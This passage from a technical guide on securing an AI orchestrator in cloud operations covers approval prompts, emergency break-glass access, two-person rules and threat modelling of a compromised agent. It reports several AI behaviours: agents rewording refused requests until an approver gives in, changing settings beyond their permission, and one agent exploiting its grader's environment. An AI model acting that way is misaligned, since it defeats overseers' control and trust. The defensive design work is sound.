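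The approver therefore needs facts from the broker. Anthropic found the same weakness in automated reviewers. Anthropic hides the agent's messages from its reviewer so that the agent can't argue for a bad decision. When it tried including those messages and the results of the agent's tool calls, the reviewer did worse on a test set of actions that went beyond what users wanted.

Course slides from UT Austin advise showing the approver the targets, values, timing and preconditions of a change, because "approve deployment" is too vague. Suppose the orchestrator asks to restore the example company's orders database. The approver could see this:

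| Information | Example | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Exact change | Replace the orders database in the second region with the 02:00 backup | The request the broker will carry out |
| Reach | 14 services use this database | The cloud platform |
| Present state | The database is working and has accepted 3,100 orders since 02:00 | A query by the broker |
| Independent evidence | No open alert for this database | The separate monitoring system |
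| Undo | The broker will keep the current database for seven days | The broker's settings |
| Orchestrator's explanation | The database is corrupt | The orchestrator, unconfirmed |

The third and fourth rows give the approver good reason to refuse. Without those rows, they would see only a plausible request from an agent that claims to have found corruption.

Hossain and colleagues measured how much this kind of information helps. In their main example, a user lets an agent send summary totals to an auditor. Planted instructions lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file and ask to send it to the same auditor. The recipient and the tool are permitted, so the approver can spot the problem only by knowing what went into the file.

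| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the combined effect in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

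Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The summary statement may have helped further, but with only 20 people in each group, the difference could be due to chance. When the problem depended on a chain of earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with or without the statement. For changes that build on one another, the owner should therefore have the broker check the combined result against written rules before it asks anyone to approve them.

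### Binding the approval to the action that runs

An accurate prompt doesn't help if the agent can run something else after the approval. Weng's design prevents this in five steps:

1. A mediator outside the agent intercepts the real action.
2. The mediator decodes any hidden commands and works out what the action does. If it can't tell, it marks the action as uninspectable.
3. The approver sees the result through a channel that the agent can't write to or answer.
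4. The mediator stores the approval with a hash of the action, which is a short code that changes if any part of the action changes.
5. Before the action runs, the mediator computes the hash again and refuses any action that doesn't match.

Weng's prototype refused all three swapped actions in its tests, but its inspection of commands had limits. It let through 10% of 1,330 known ways to misuse ordinary programs without a prompt, all through programs on its trusted list. It also marked 87% of 28,798 examples of normal use as uninspectable. A shorter trusted list would let fewer attacks through but produce more prompts. The prototype covers the analysis and the hash, but Weng assumes that the interception and the secure channel work, and did not test whether people understand the prompts.

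The example company can avoid most of this trade-off, because the requests its orchestrator sends to the broker contain fixed fields instead of arbitrary commands. The broker can then describe every request exactly. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that some products let an approver edit a request before approving it. If the approver does so, the broker has to compute the hash from the edited version.

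A matching hash still doesn't guarantee that the action will have the effect the approver expected. Suppose a person approves a restart of every service labelled "batch" when five services have that label. If a colleague labels another forty before the restart runs, the request has the same hash but affects 45 services. *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* calls this stale consent. In its tests of 1,377 requests written by language models, approving only the request let a broader effect through in 7.8% of cases. The paper's system, EffectGuard, let none through. It works out the effect without making the change, asks for approval of that effect, and checks just before execution that the effect hasn't grown. The company can avoid many of these cases by having the broker replace the label with a list of named services before anyone approves the request.

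An approval should also expire and work only once, like one of the broker's certificates. *LEANGUARD* (2026) sets the same single-use rule for users' confirmations.

An approved action can also have side effects that nobody listed. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which marking an invoice as paid triggers a database rule that adds a notification. The software described in the paper makes the change provisionally, compares everything that changed with what the approver accepted, and cancels it all if the two differ. In one set of tests, it rejected the unapproved results in all 39 combinations of task and fault. This method requires a system that can hold changes open for inspection. If an outside service makes the change immediately, the software can only detect the difference afterwards and stop later steps.

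Refusals need a similar rule. Agents often look for a workaround after a refusal, so the orchestrator might reword the request and ask again until a tired approver agrees. Anthropic's automated reviewer stops the agent and calls a person after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. The example company's broker could apply the same limit to refusals by a person and block further requests about that incident until an engineer has looked into it.

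### The attention that approval takes

Suppose the example company gives its orchestrator more work, and it now makes 200 requests a day. If a person spends three minutes checking each one, the checks take ten hours, which is more than a working day. If written rules settle 90% of the requests automatically, the person can check the remaining 20 in an hour.

Without such rules, people would probably hurry to save time. Yan's participants spent about 142 seconds on 18 decisions, or roughly 8 seconds each. At that speed, a person could answer all 200 requests in less than half an hour. An owner whose approvers finish that quickly should doubt that they are checking the requests.

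Filtering requests before a person reviews them can catch more harmful ones, even if the filter makes mistakes. Suppose the rules wrongly let 10% of harmful requests skip review, and the approver refuses 17% of the rest, as Anthropic's testers did early in a session. The approver then stops about 15% of all harmful requests (0.9 × 17%). An approver who reviews all 200 requests and refuses 5% of the harmful ones, as the testers did later on, stops a third as many. This comparison assumes that a shorter list keeps people alert, which Yan's results put in some doubt.

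A language model could do the filtering, but it would miss some dangerous requests. Anthropic's reviewing model wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's employees, but allowed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. The example company could use such a model as an additional check on automatic actions, while written rules determine which requests go to a person.

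### When asking is worth the delay

The case against human approval is that it slows repairs and becomes a formality. Anthropic's data on real use support the claim that it becomes a formality. Among sessions its safety system flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer. This evidence is weaker than a controlled study, because users may have chosen manual approval for riskier work, and a language model graded the harm.

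According to Anthropic, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes but only 3% of individual permission requests. Some of the plan rejections probably reflect taste rather than danger, but they show that people read plans closely enough to disagree with them. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

An owner can estimate whether approval is worthwhile for a particular action. Let *p* be the share of requests that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong requests that the approver catches, *D* the damage from a wrong action, and *W* the cost of waiting for an answer when the request is right. If the approver never refuses a good request, asking is worthwhile when:

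*p* × *c* × *D* > (1 − *p*) × *W*

Suppose 10% of requests to restart a whole region are wrong, and restarting a healthy region disrupts its 150 services for three hours, or 27,000 service-minutes. If the approver takes 15 minutes to answer while the region is down, the wait adds 2,250 service-minutes of downtime. The approver would have to catch at least 75% of the wrong requests to justify the delay, which is about the best rate in Hossain and colleagues' study. If the approver answers in five minutes, catching 25% is enough. The company should therefore keep this approval only if someone on call can respond quickly.

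A restore that overwrites live data gives a very different result. Suppose again that 10% of requests are wrong, that the owner considers a day's lost orders as bad as 100,000 service-minutes of downtime, and that a 15-minute wait affects the 14 services that use the database. The wait then totals 210 service-minutes, so approval is worthwhile if the approver catches about 2% of wrong requests, a rate that even the tired testers in Anthropic's study exceeded.

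If the company keeps the old database so that it can undo a wrong restore within an hour, the damage falls to 14 × 60 = 840 service-minutes. Even a perfect approver would then prevent less downtime than waiting for approval causes, and the risk of leaking customer data would be the only remaining reason to require approval.

The probabilities here are invented, but an owner can measure *c* by occasionally sending approvers harmful requests that the broker is set never to run. If the approvers accept most of them, the owner should narrow the action, make it reversible or forbid it. Some actions reserved for human administrators, such as creating a super-user, can do so much damage that they need more than one person's approval.

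## Break-glass access: emergency override by more than one person

People may have to approve the most dangerous actions during an outage, when the broker is down and administrators can't log in as usual. Companies therefore prepare break-glass access, an emergency route past the normal limits. Using it raises an alarm, and colleagues review the use afterwards. The name comes from fire alarms that tell people to break the glass (Barrett, Joyner and colleagues, *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter of Google's 2020 book *Building Secure and Reliable Systems*). An owner can combine this route with multi-party approval, which lets an action run only after two or more authorised people agree to it.

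### Three emergencies that need different rights

Engineers use the term "break-glass" for three situations that are easy to confuse. The table gives an example of each at the example company.

| Emergency | Example | Who may start it | What two people may approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| The orchestrator or broker is down | The broker can't reach the login service, so it issues no leases | Any engineer on call | A temporary right for a person to repair the fault |
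| The orchestrator needs a right beyond its envelope | The orchestrator traces failed logins to a firewall rule in the identity and networking zone, which it can't change | The orchestrator or an engineer | That one change, which a person or the broker carries out |
| Someone wants a safety limit switched off | The monitoring system has failed, so the broker refuses every restart for lack of an independent alert | The engineer leading the response | Restarts without that check, in one region, for one hour |

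Confusing these situations can open far more access than a repair needs. If the broker fails, a hurried administrator might remove the policy that lets only the broker make high-risk changes. This would let engineers make those changes, along with every other identity that has broad permissions, including any that an attacker has stolen. Engineers can instead repair the broker through the policy's exemption for emergency access, which keeps the other identities blocked.

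The orchestrator may request a repair beyond its envelope, or report that a limit is blocking one, because it might be the first to find the fault. It may never approve a request, because an attacker who controlled it would then need to deceive only one person instead of two. Even two people can't grant it anything its ceiling forbids. If an emergency requires creating a super-user, a person has to do it.

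A company has to settle these roles before an emergency. Stark and Wilkie recommend authorising emergency decisions in advance instead of improvising them, and they note that few cloud security frameworks specify who may approve privileged changes during a crisis.

### From declaration to review

Suppose an administrator mistypes a firewall rule and cuts the login service off from the three production regions. The broker can't issue credentials, so neither the orchestrator nor the engineers can repair the fault in the usual way. The emergency could go as follows:

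1. The engineer on call declares that the broker is down, opens incident 5203 and names the firewall as the thing to repair. The declaration gives nobody any rights.
2. The engineer proves her identity with a physical security key that works without the login service.
3. Two administrators each read the exact change on their own device, compare it with the separate monitoring system and approve it. Either of them can refuse.
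4. An emergency issuer, which runs outside the identity and networking zone, lets the engineer edit that zone's firewall rules for 30 minutes.
5. The issuer alerts all the administrators and security staff. Nobody involved in the request can cancel the alert.
6. The issuer records every command and sends the record to the backups zone, where the engineer can't alter it.
7. Logins work again after 12 minutes, and the engineer gives the right back. If she forgets, the issuer withdraws it at 30 minutes.
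8. An administrator replaces any password or key that someone took out of storage, in case anyone copied it.
9. The next day, an engineer who took no part compares the record with the stated purpose and looks for a way to avoid the same emergency in future.

The fourth step is the hardest to prepare, because a narrow right exists only if someone foresaw the need for it. Otherwise, Barrett and colleagues explain, the company has to give an engineer an open session on the machine or direct use of a powerful credential. A log entry that a session was opened reveals little about what the engineer did in it, and a knowledgeable insider can evade many recording tools. Barrett and colleagues suggest sending such work through a restricted machine that has no internet access, connects only to the relevant systems and can require a colleague to approve each command. The example company could prepare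 narrow rights for likely faults in the firewall, login service and broker, and reserve open sessions for everything else.

One person should also not be able to delete audit records alone, even in an emergency. *Dual Authorization*, the security company Tenable's copy of a US government control, describes a rule requiring two people to approve the deletion or movement of audit records.

### Emergency accounts

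Removing all standing privilege can lock a company out of its own systems. Microsoft's directory lets a company require approval to activate its most powerful roles. If the company names no approvers, administrators whose roles are already active become the approvers. If no administrator has an active role, nobody can approve requests, and the company can no longer administer its directory.

To prevent this, Microsoft advises companies to create at least two emergency accounts. Each one should:

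- hold the Global Administrator role permanently
- exist only in the cloud, so that it doesn't depend on the company's own login servers
- use a different sign-in method from the administrators' ordinary accounts, such as a security key instead of a phone app
- be exempt from sign-in policies that could block it
- trigger an alert at every sign-in.

Microsoft also recommends keeping the credentials in fireproof safes in separate places and using the accounts only from a designated secure computer.

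These accounts are an exception to the rule against standing privilege. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) distinguishes "emergency accounts" from "accounts of last resort". A company creates emergency accounts quickly in a crisis, and the controls include removing or disabling them automatically after a set time. Accounts of last resort stay available indefinitely. Microsoft's emergency accounts are accounts of last resort in this sense, so their security depends on the safe and the alarm rather than on an expiry date.

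Microsoft's checklist doesn't require a second person. Someone who obtained the credential could therefore act alone with the same role that the intruder at Stryker reportedly created. The example company could split the credential by giving some administrators the security key and others its PIN, but splitting it would make the account harder to use in an emergency. Suppose three people can fetch the key, three others know the PIN, and each person is reachable within ten minutes with probability 0.6. The company could then reach people with both halves in that time 88% of the time, compared with 96% if any two of the six people were enough.

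### The Facebook outage of 2021

An emergency route is useless if it depends on the system that has failed. On 4 October 2021, Facebook's services went down for about six hours, affecting some 3 billion users by the company's own count, according to APNIC Labs' *Learning from Facebook’s Mistakes*. Facebook (2021) described the sequence the next day:

1. During routine maintenance, engineers ran a command meant to measure spare capacity on the backbone, the network that links Facebook's data centres. The command disconnected all of them. An audit tool should have blocked it, but the tool had a bug.
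2. Facebook's DNS servers, which translate web names into network addresses, stop advertising their own location when they can't reach the data centres. They all did so, and the rest of the internet could no longer find Facebook.
3. The loss of DNS broke many of the internal tools that engineers used to investigate outages. The out-of-band network, a separate route to the equipment, was also down.
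4. Facebook sent engineers to the data centres, where physical security made it slow to get in and the equipment was hard to modify by design.

A second approver might not have prevented Facebook's outage, because the command looked like it would only take a measurement. Outsiders can't tell what an approver would have seen, since Facebook told Communications of the ACM that it had nothing to add about the audit tool.

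Facebook had often rehearsed losing a service, a data centre or a whole region, but had never rehearsed losing the backbone. It credits those drills for the smooth restart once the backbone was restored. APNIC Labs recommends separate infrastructure, routes and DNS domains for the tools that control a service. Facebook's experience with its out-of-band network shows that a separate route also needs testing with the main network switched off.

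The example company should list everything that its emergency route uses: the network, DNS, the sign-in method, the approvers' phones, the door to the room and the store for the logs. It can then switch each one off in a drill. The door belongs on the list because electronic locks may depend on the company's network. An expert speculated in Popular Science's *Facebook has an explanation for its massive Monday outage* that Facebook's badges had failed for this reason, although Facebook's account doesn't mention badges.

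An emergency switch can also depend on the systems that are failing. In a Google Cloud outage in June 2025, engineers found the cause within 10 minutes, but the switch that bypassed the fault was ready only after about 25 minutes and fully in place after about 40. BTW Media, a technology news site, attributes part of the delay to distributing the switch through the failing systems.

Facebook defended the security that had slowed its engineers, arguing that better everyday protection was worth a slower recovery from a rare event. Infosecurity Magazine's *The Facebook Outage and the Case for Cyber-Resilience* questions whether that trade-off was necessary. Facebook could probably have kept its strict data-centre security and still recovered sooner if its out-of-band network had worked. But a second network gives attackers another way in, so it needs protection too. According to Barrett and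 colleagues, Google accepts emergency connections to its network only from "panic rooms", which have extra physical security.

### Google's practice and dual authorisation

Google uses multi-party approval in ordinary work as well. Its engineers run risky administrative commands through a program called Tool Proxy. In one example, an engineer asks to stop a production job. The proxy checks that the engineer belongs to the administrators' group, waits for someone in a separate group of lead administrators to approve, runs the command and logs it. The servers refuse direct connections except in break-glass situations.

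Tool Proxy is part of Zero Touch Prod, a Google project that requires every production change to be made by automation, checked beforehand by software, or made by an engineer through an audited break-glass route. Google estimates that the project could have prevented or reduced about 13% of "all Google-evaluated outages". To get this figure, Google set criteria for which outages were in scope, studied a sample of its incident reports and extrapolated the result, according to *Zero Touch Prod* (Czapiński and Wolafka, 2019), a conference talk by two Google engineers.

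Their slides give the figure as 13% of outages in scope, so the share of all outages could be lower. They don't give the sample size. The figure covers automation, software checks and rate limits as well as approval, so it doesn't show how many outages a second approver would have stopped.

NIST calls the two-person rule dual authorisation. Its current text, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Dual Authorization*, suggests rotating the duty among people to make collusion harder. NIST also asks organisations to consider the risk of requiring two people when public or environmental safety depends on an immediate response. An older version, reproduced by Tenable, said that organisations do not require dual authorisation in such cases, while the newer wording leaves the decision to the owner. None of the standard sets in NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems* includes this control, so a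 company can meet even the strictest set without a two-person rule.

Requiring a second approver doesn't help if that person can't refuse. Barrett and colleagues warn that an engineer may hesitate to reject a suspicious request from a manager or from someone standing at their desk. They suggest letting approvers refer a request to the security team afterwards, or auditing a share of approvals independently.

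Approval by two people can also fail if one attacker controls both of their computers. For very risky operations, Google asks the requester to confirm on a specially secured phone as well. The phone confirmation protects against an attacker who controls many of the company's computers, and the second approver protects against a dishonest employee. Barrett and colleagues recommend using both.

### How much a second approver adds

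Suppose each approver agrees to 5% of bad requests. If two approvers judge independently, both agree to 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of bad requests, or one in 400.

Two approvers are rarely fully independent, because both may rely on the same false summary. If each wrongly approves 5% of bad requests, and half of those errors come from a shared cause, both will approve 2.5% of bad requests for that reason and about another 0.06% through separate errors. The total is about 2.6%, ten times the 0.25% expected if their errors were independent.

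An error rate of 5% is also optimistic. Hossain and colleagues and Anthropic each studied ordinary approval prompts, and the table repeats the calculation with the rates at which people in those studies approved bad requests.

| One approver | Two independent approvers | Two approvers, half of errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (assumed) | 0.25% | 2.6% |
| 24.2% (Hossain and colleagues, best display) | 5.9% | 13.8% |
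| 55.0% (Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt) | 30.3% | 37.9% |
| 86.4% (Anthropic's testers) | 74.6% | 76.1% |

Adding a second approver achieves little if the first one barely reads the request. Giving the two approvers different evidence helps more. For example, one could check the change while the other checks the monitoring system for signs of the reported fault. Neither should see the other's answer before giving their own.

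Two approvers are also harder to find than one. If each person has a 60% chance of being reachable within ten minutes, the company can find two from a pool of five 91% of the time and from a pool of eight 99% of the time. But a larger pool gives an attacker more people to try. The third column below assumes that someone can keep asking until two people agree, and that each approver wrongly agrees 5% of the time. The fourth assumes a 1% yearly chance that an attacker takes over any given approver's account. Both columns treat the approvers as independent.

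| People in the pool | Two reachable within ten minutes | Two agree to a bad request | Attacker controls two accounts in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36% | 0.25% | 0.01% |
| 3 | 65% | 0.7% | 0.03% |
| 5 | 91% | 2.3% | 0.1% |
| 8 | 99% | 5.7% | 0.3% |

With eight people to ask, asking repeatedly makes a bad request more than 20 times as likely to be approved. The company can prevent this by letting a single refusal block the request until the security team has reviewed it, although one mistaken refusal can then delay a good repair.

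The figures for reaching approvers are too high because they leave out causes that could make several approvers unreachable at once. If there is a 5% chance that the outage also cuts off everyone's phones, the 99% falls to 94%. Approvers should therefore have at least two ways to answer that don't fail together, such as the office network and a mobile network.

### How break-glass access goes wrong

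The most common danger is probably that engineers will use break-glass access for ordinary work if it is faster than the normal route. Its alarms will then no longer indicate an emergency. *ZitPit* (Taylor, Brousseau and colleagues, 2026), a paper on controlling the software that AI agents install, warns that people will bypass a control plane that is too brittle. It lists slow approvals and frequent break-glass use among the drawbacks that an owner has to watch.

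Czapiński and Wolafka suggest counting how often people use emergency procedures when there is no emergency. Some Google teams review each week's uses at a team meeting, where colleagues can spot someone who keeps opening a system without needing it. If the same task keeps requiring break-glass access, the company should build a safer way to do it.

Shared accounts make it harder to establish who acted. Microsoft mainly advises not tying emergency accounts to any individual and keeping the credentials where several administrators can reach them. It also allows a separate emergency account for each administrator, which makes people more accountable and lets them work remotely. NIST says organisations may want to prohibit certain types of account, including shared and emergency accounts, because of their risk. If the example company shares an account, two people should sign a record whenever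 someone opens the safe, and the company should change the combination when anyone with access leaves.

An emergency account that nobody tests may not work when someone needs it. From 15 October 2024, Microsoft required a second sign-in factor for its main administration websites, and the security company NVISO (2024) pointed out that the rule covered emergency accounts. An account with only a long password in a safe would have stopped working on those sites.

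Microsoft now recommends testing emergency accounts at least every 90 days. Its *Plan and implement emergency access (breakglass) accounts* warns that companies may otherwise discover expired credentials, disabled accounts or broken alerts during a crisis. Suppose some change breaks an account once every two years on average, and nobody notices until the next test. The account would be broken about 6% of the time with tests every 90 days, and about 21% of the time with yearly tests. A second account helps less than it seems to, because a new sign-in rule may break both at once.

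An attacker can also stage an emergency. A compromised orchestrator could cause a real fault in a zone it controls and then request rights in another zone to repair it. The monitoring system would confirm the fault, so the approvers also have to ask what caused it and whether the requested rights would fix it. Narrow, short-lived rights limit the damage if the approvers get this wrong.

Attackers can also force both people to cooperate. *Two-Person Control* (Pedersen, 2017), a Sandia National Laboratories report, describes a 1983 robbery at a Brink's-Mat warehouse near Heathrow, where two guards each knew part of the vault's combination. An employee identified the guards to the robbers, who threatened them both until they opened the vault, which held £26 million in gold, platinum and diamonds. In 2004, robbers took £26.5 million from the Northern Bank in Belfast by threatening the families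 of two officials who had keys to the vault.

In both robberies, the criminals knew which two people to threaten. The example company could make it harder to know whom to threaten by choosing two approvers at random from everyone who answers within ten minutes. If an attacker controlled two people in a pool of eight and both always answered, the system would choose both of them about 10% of the time. The company would have to wait the full ten minutes before every approval, so this method suits only the most dangerous rights.

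### One person now or two people first

Some engineers would rather let one person act at once and have colleagues review the action afterwards. A review may deter an honest employee from taking shortcuts and may catch a dishonest one, but it does little against an attacker who has stolen an administrator's credential and doesn't care who finds out. It also comes after the damage, which can happen in seconds.

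Czapiński and Wolafka show how the risk of a major outage grows with the number of people who can act alone. If each engineer has a 0.1% chance of making a mistake that causes one, a team of 14 has a 1.4% chance of at least one major outage, and a team of 1,400 has a more than 75% chance.

Suppose five administrators at the example company can use the emergency route, and each has a 1% chance per year of losing control of their account to an attacker. If one person can act alone, an attacker has a 4.9% chance per year of getting in. If two must agree, the chance is about 0.1%. Suppose also that the company has six emergencies a year, each taking down a region of 150 services, and that finding the second approver adds ten minutes to each outage. This adds 9,000 service-minutes of downtime a year.

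| What an attacker could do | Damage (service-minutes) | Expected yearly damage, one person | Expected yearly damage, two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take down all 600 services for a day | 864,000 | 42,300 | 850 |
| Restart one healthy region | 27,000 | 1,320 | 26 |

For a right that could take down the whole company, requiring a second approver prevents about 41,500 service-minutes of expected damage, far more than the delay causes. Even if half of the takeovers gave an attacker two accounts at once, the second approver would still prevent about 21,000. For a right that can only restart one region, a second approver prevents about 1,300 service-minutes of damage but the delay adds 9,000, so one person should act at once and face a review afterwards. With these invented figures, the two rules work equally well for a right that could take down all 600 services for about five hours.

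The calculation leaves out data that the company could never recover. Rights to delete data, change backups or create super-users should therefore always need two people.

The company also has to decide what happens when nobody can find a second approver. Czapiński and Wolafka's design drops only the control that has failed. If the approval service is down, an engineer can request a one-person operation with a written reason, and that request should probably alert the security staff. If the proxy can't reach something it depends on, it can switch to an emergency mode, for example by storing its logs locally. The engineer asks for temporary direct access to production only if the proxy itself is down.

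The example company could do something similar by letting one person use narrow, reversible rights in a single zone if no second approver responds within 15 minutes. An attacker could try to trigger this exception by blocking the approvers' phones, so the exception should not cover any right that always needs two people.

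## Testing what a compromised orchestrator can still do

Leases, approvals and emergency routes all have exceptions, and an attacker who takes over the orchestrator will look for ways to combine those exceptions. An owner can work through one attack on paper to see how far it would get, then test whether the real system behaves as assumed.

### Fifteen minutes in control

Suppose an attacker takes over the example company's orchestrator and tries to delete as much as possible. Engineers notice after 15 minutes and immediately cut off all the orchestrator's access. Until then, the attacker chooses every tool it calls and every value it sends. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) designs limits for agents on Kubernetes under the same assumption.

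The company could be using any of four designs:

- Super-user: the orchestrator holds one credential with every right over all 600 services.
- Six zone credentials: the orchestrator permanently holds a separate credential for each zone, with every right in that zone.
- Zone leases: an issuer outside the AI lends the orchestrator one zone's credential for 20 minutes. It won't lend another until the 20 minutes are over, even if the orchestrator returns the first one early, and it never lends the identity and networking zone.
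- Brokered leases: each lease covers only what the orchestrator's four jobs need. A broker makes every change, allows ten an hour in each zone and never deletes a production disk. A person must approve any other request that deletes or overwrites data, or that reads a backup. Only a human administrator can delete backups.

The calculation also assumes that:

- the attacker can delete 440 services a minute, the rate at which the intruder at Stryker reportedly wiped devices
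- the company backs up its data once a day, and the cloud provider keeps no copies of its own
- the company's source code is stored outside the six zones
- the issuer, the broker and the cloud platform work as designed
- a service counts as damaged only if the attacker changes it directly.

Each column in the table shows the worst that an attacker with that single aim could do.

| Design | Destroyed | Data read | Interrupted | What the company can restore |
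|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super-user | 600 services | All stored data | 600 services | Software, from source code, but no data |
| Six zone credentials | 600 services | All stored data | 600 services | Software, from source code, but no data |
| Zone leases | 150 services | Data from all 450 production services, through the backups zone | 150 services | All 150, with up to a day's data missing |
| Brokered leases | None without approval | Logs from 592 services, but no stored data without approval | 10 services | All 10, by reversing the changes |

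The first two designs do equally badly. Zone leases save 450 services, but only because the issuer makes the orchestrator wait between zones. Deleting a region's 150 services takes about 20 seconds. If the orchestrator could return each lease early and lease the next zone immediately, the attacker could destroy 588 services, including the backups, in about 80 seconds plus the time to request the leases. An issuer that accepts early returns should therefore keep the orchestrator out of other zones until the original lease would have expired.

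Noticing the attack sooner would hardly help with the first three designs, because the attacker finishes within two minutes. It would help a great deal with brokered leases, because the attacker can make only 10 changes in the first 15 minutes and about 30 in an hour, and would need about 19 hours to reach all 580 services that the orchestrator may change.

### The damage that remains

Under brokered leases, the attacker can still interrupt ten services with requests that look ordinary. Podala Narasimha's sample rules forbid an agent from reducing a service to zero copies but allow a cut from twenty copies to one, which could bring the service down at a busy time. The company could set a minimum number of copies based on current traffic, but no set of rules will catch every unwise change.

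Ordinary Kubernetes roles are especially weak against this kind of misuse because they don't check the content of a change. In *KubeFence* (2025), researchers recorded the requests that five programs made in normal use and wrote a role for each that allowed only those kinds of request. The roles blocked none of the harmful configurations the researchers then submitted, while rules that checked individual fields blocked them all. The researchers were testing their own rules against known attacks, so the rules may not block every new one, but the results show that an owner can't rely on roles alone.

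The count of ten services may also understate the harm. If the attacker picks a service that 50 others depend on, those 50 could fail too. The broker could apply a lower hourly limit to shared services.

The attacker can also read logs from 592 services, which may include customers' names, addresses or session tokens. Even if the orchestrator's internet access is blocked, this data may still leave in prompts sent to another company that hosts the model. Tools should therefore strip personal details and credentials from logs before returning them to the orchestrator.

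Small harmful changes are harder to spot than deletions because honest agents make them too. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) reports 3,000 trials in which AI agents repaired faults in live test applications, with no attacker. In 448 of the 1,948 failures, the agent changed a setting that the task did not permit it to change. Some agents applied the complete repair and then spoiled it. In 145 trials they moved a maintenance window to another unsafe time, and in 38 they raised a limit on database connections above its safe maximum.

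An attacker who made the same changes on purpose could look like an orchestrator making mistakes. Podala Narasimha suggests a circuit breaker, which stops the agent and alerts a person when a change doesn't ease the problem that prompted it. That would catch many changes with an immediate effect, but it would probably miss one that does harm weeks later, such as rolling a service back to an old version with a known security flaw.

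Finally, the attacker can mislead people. In the studies of approval prompts, people approved between 24% and 86% of bad requests, so a request to overwrite a working database might succeed. The company could undo the overwrite but not a leak of customer data from the backup. The attacker may not need an approval prompt, because if the orchestrator's incident report lists a healthy disk as the cause of a fault, an engineer with wider rights might delete the disk. Engineers should check such reports against the separate monitoring system before acting on them.

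### Six tests on the real system

The damage table is accurate only if the company's settings match the design, and Podala Narasimha warns that policies spread across many tools drift apart. Six tests can reveal where the settings differ from the design. To run them safely, testers can create an unused disk, database and role in each zone, with the same protection as the real ones. The intervals below are suggestions, apart from Microsoft's 90 days for emergency accounts.

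| Test | Result that matches the design | What a different result means | Repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the orchestrator's credentials to a tester | The tester reaches nothing outside the inventory | The inventory is incomplete, so the damage could be greater than calculated | Every six months, and after adding a tool |
| Try forbidden actions | The system refuses and logs every one | An attacker could do the same, or could try without anyone knowing | Daily, and after each policy change |
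| Time a revocation | Every system refuses the credential within the planned delay | An attacker keeps access after engineers think they have removed it | Monthly |
| Cut off the broker | Only the planned exceptions continue | The limits disappear when the broker fails, or repairs stop sooner than planned | Every three months |
| Rehearse an emergency override | Two people approve in time, the alarm reaches their colleagues and the right expires | People may be locked out in a crisis, or able to act unseen | Every 90 days |
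| Restore from backup | The service works with complete data after a restart | The backup may be useless after a real attack | Nightly for one database, yearly for a region |

The first tester should be someone who didn't design the limits. They need access to the orchestrator's machine as well as a list of its credentials, since a forgotten file may hold a credential that isn't on the list. Finding nothing is only weak evidence that the limits work, because a different tester might succeed. While Fu and colleagues were developing their benchmark, an agent exploited a flaw in the test environment to run its own code on the machine that graded it.

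A program can run the second test. The example company has six zones and four kinds of operation (reading, changing services, deleting data, and administering), which makes 24 combinations. With the leases and approvals its jobs need, the orchestrator should succeed in ten of them, reading in all six zones and changing services in four. The other 14 should fail. The program has to try all 24, because if the permitted requests also fail, the refusals may only mean that the credential has expired.

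A tester times a revocation by sending a harmless change every second to each system that accepts the orchestrator's credentials. An engineer then uses the kill switch, which Podala Narasimha describes as one rehearsed action that withdraws the agent's identity, shuts it down, isolates its network and ends its sessions. Each system's revocation delay is the time from that action to the last change the system accepts. The owner should record the longest delay instead of the average, because an attacker can use whichever credential lasts longest. If the broker stops within about 5 seconds but a copied cloud token works for another 15 minutes, an attack noticed after 15 minutes can last 30 minutes in total.

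While the broker is cut off, the tester should also send changes directly to the cloud platform. If any succeed, an attacker could escape the limits by crashing the broker. The company allows single restarts for the first 15 minutes without a connection, so the test must run longer than that to show that the exception ends. Engineers should run the test in staging before production.

The emergency rehearsal is most useful when the approvers don't expect it and the login service is off. If finding the second approver takes 25 minutes, the company's ten-minute estimate of the delay is too low, and the company may need to add approvers or require two people's approval for fewer rights.

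A restored service may work at first and fail later. In 782 of the failures that Fu and colleagues recorded, the agent's change was still in place when it reported success but did not survive a restart or a recurrence of the fault. The tester should therefore restart the restored service and run it under realistic traffic before calling the test a success. The yearly test also shows how long a full recovery takes. If engineers can restore ten services an hour, a region with 150 services takes 15 hours to recover.

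### Measures worth tracking

Between tests, the owner can watch a few numbers for signs that the limits are weakening. The example company's values come from the inventory and assumptions used so far.

| Measure | Example company | What a rise may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Unused rights, as a share of all pairs of operation and service that the orchestrator holds | 176 of 1,180, or 15%, over 90 days | Someone has added rights that no job needs |
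| Elevated access | 4 zone-hours a day | The orchestrator is renewing leases by habit, or someone else is using them |
| Longest revocation delay | 15 minutes | A new system is caching old permissions |
| Emergency uses | 6 a year | The normal route is too slow, or an attacker is staging emergencies |
| Good repairs that the limits blocked | 6 a year | The limits are too narrow |
| Time until a person responds to a forbidden request | 15 minutes | Nobody is watching the alarms |

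The company keeps the unused 15% on purpose, so the owner should look for changes in the figure and not aim for zero.

The orchestrator's tools are ordinary programs, so their code can show which permissions they need even if the logs don't. The software in *Permissions on the Loose* (2026) reads an application's source code, finds every call to a cloud service, works out the permissions those calls need and compares them with the ones the developer granted. This method doesn't work for the model itself.

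The owner should also keep sending approvers occasional harmful test requests, but a handful of these reveals little about how reliable an approver is. An approver who misses a quarter of bad requests still has about a 6% chance of catching ten in a row (0.75¹⁰).

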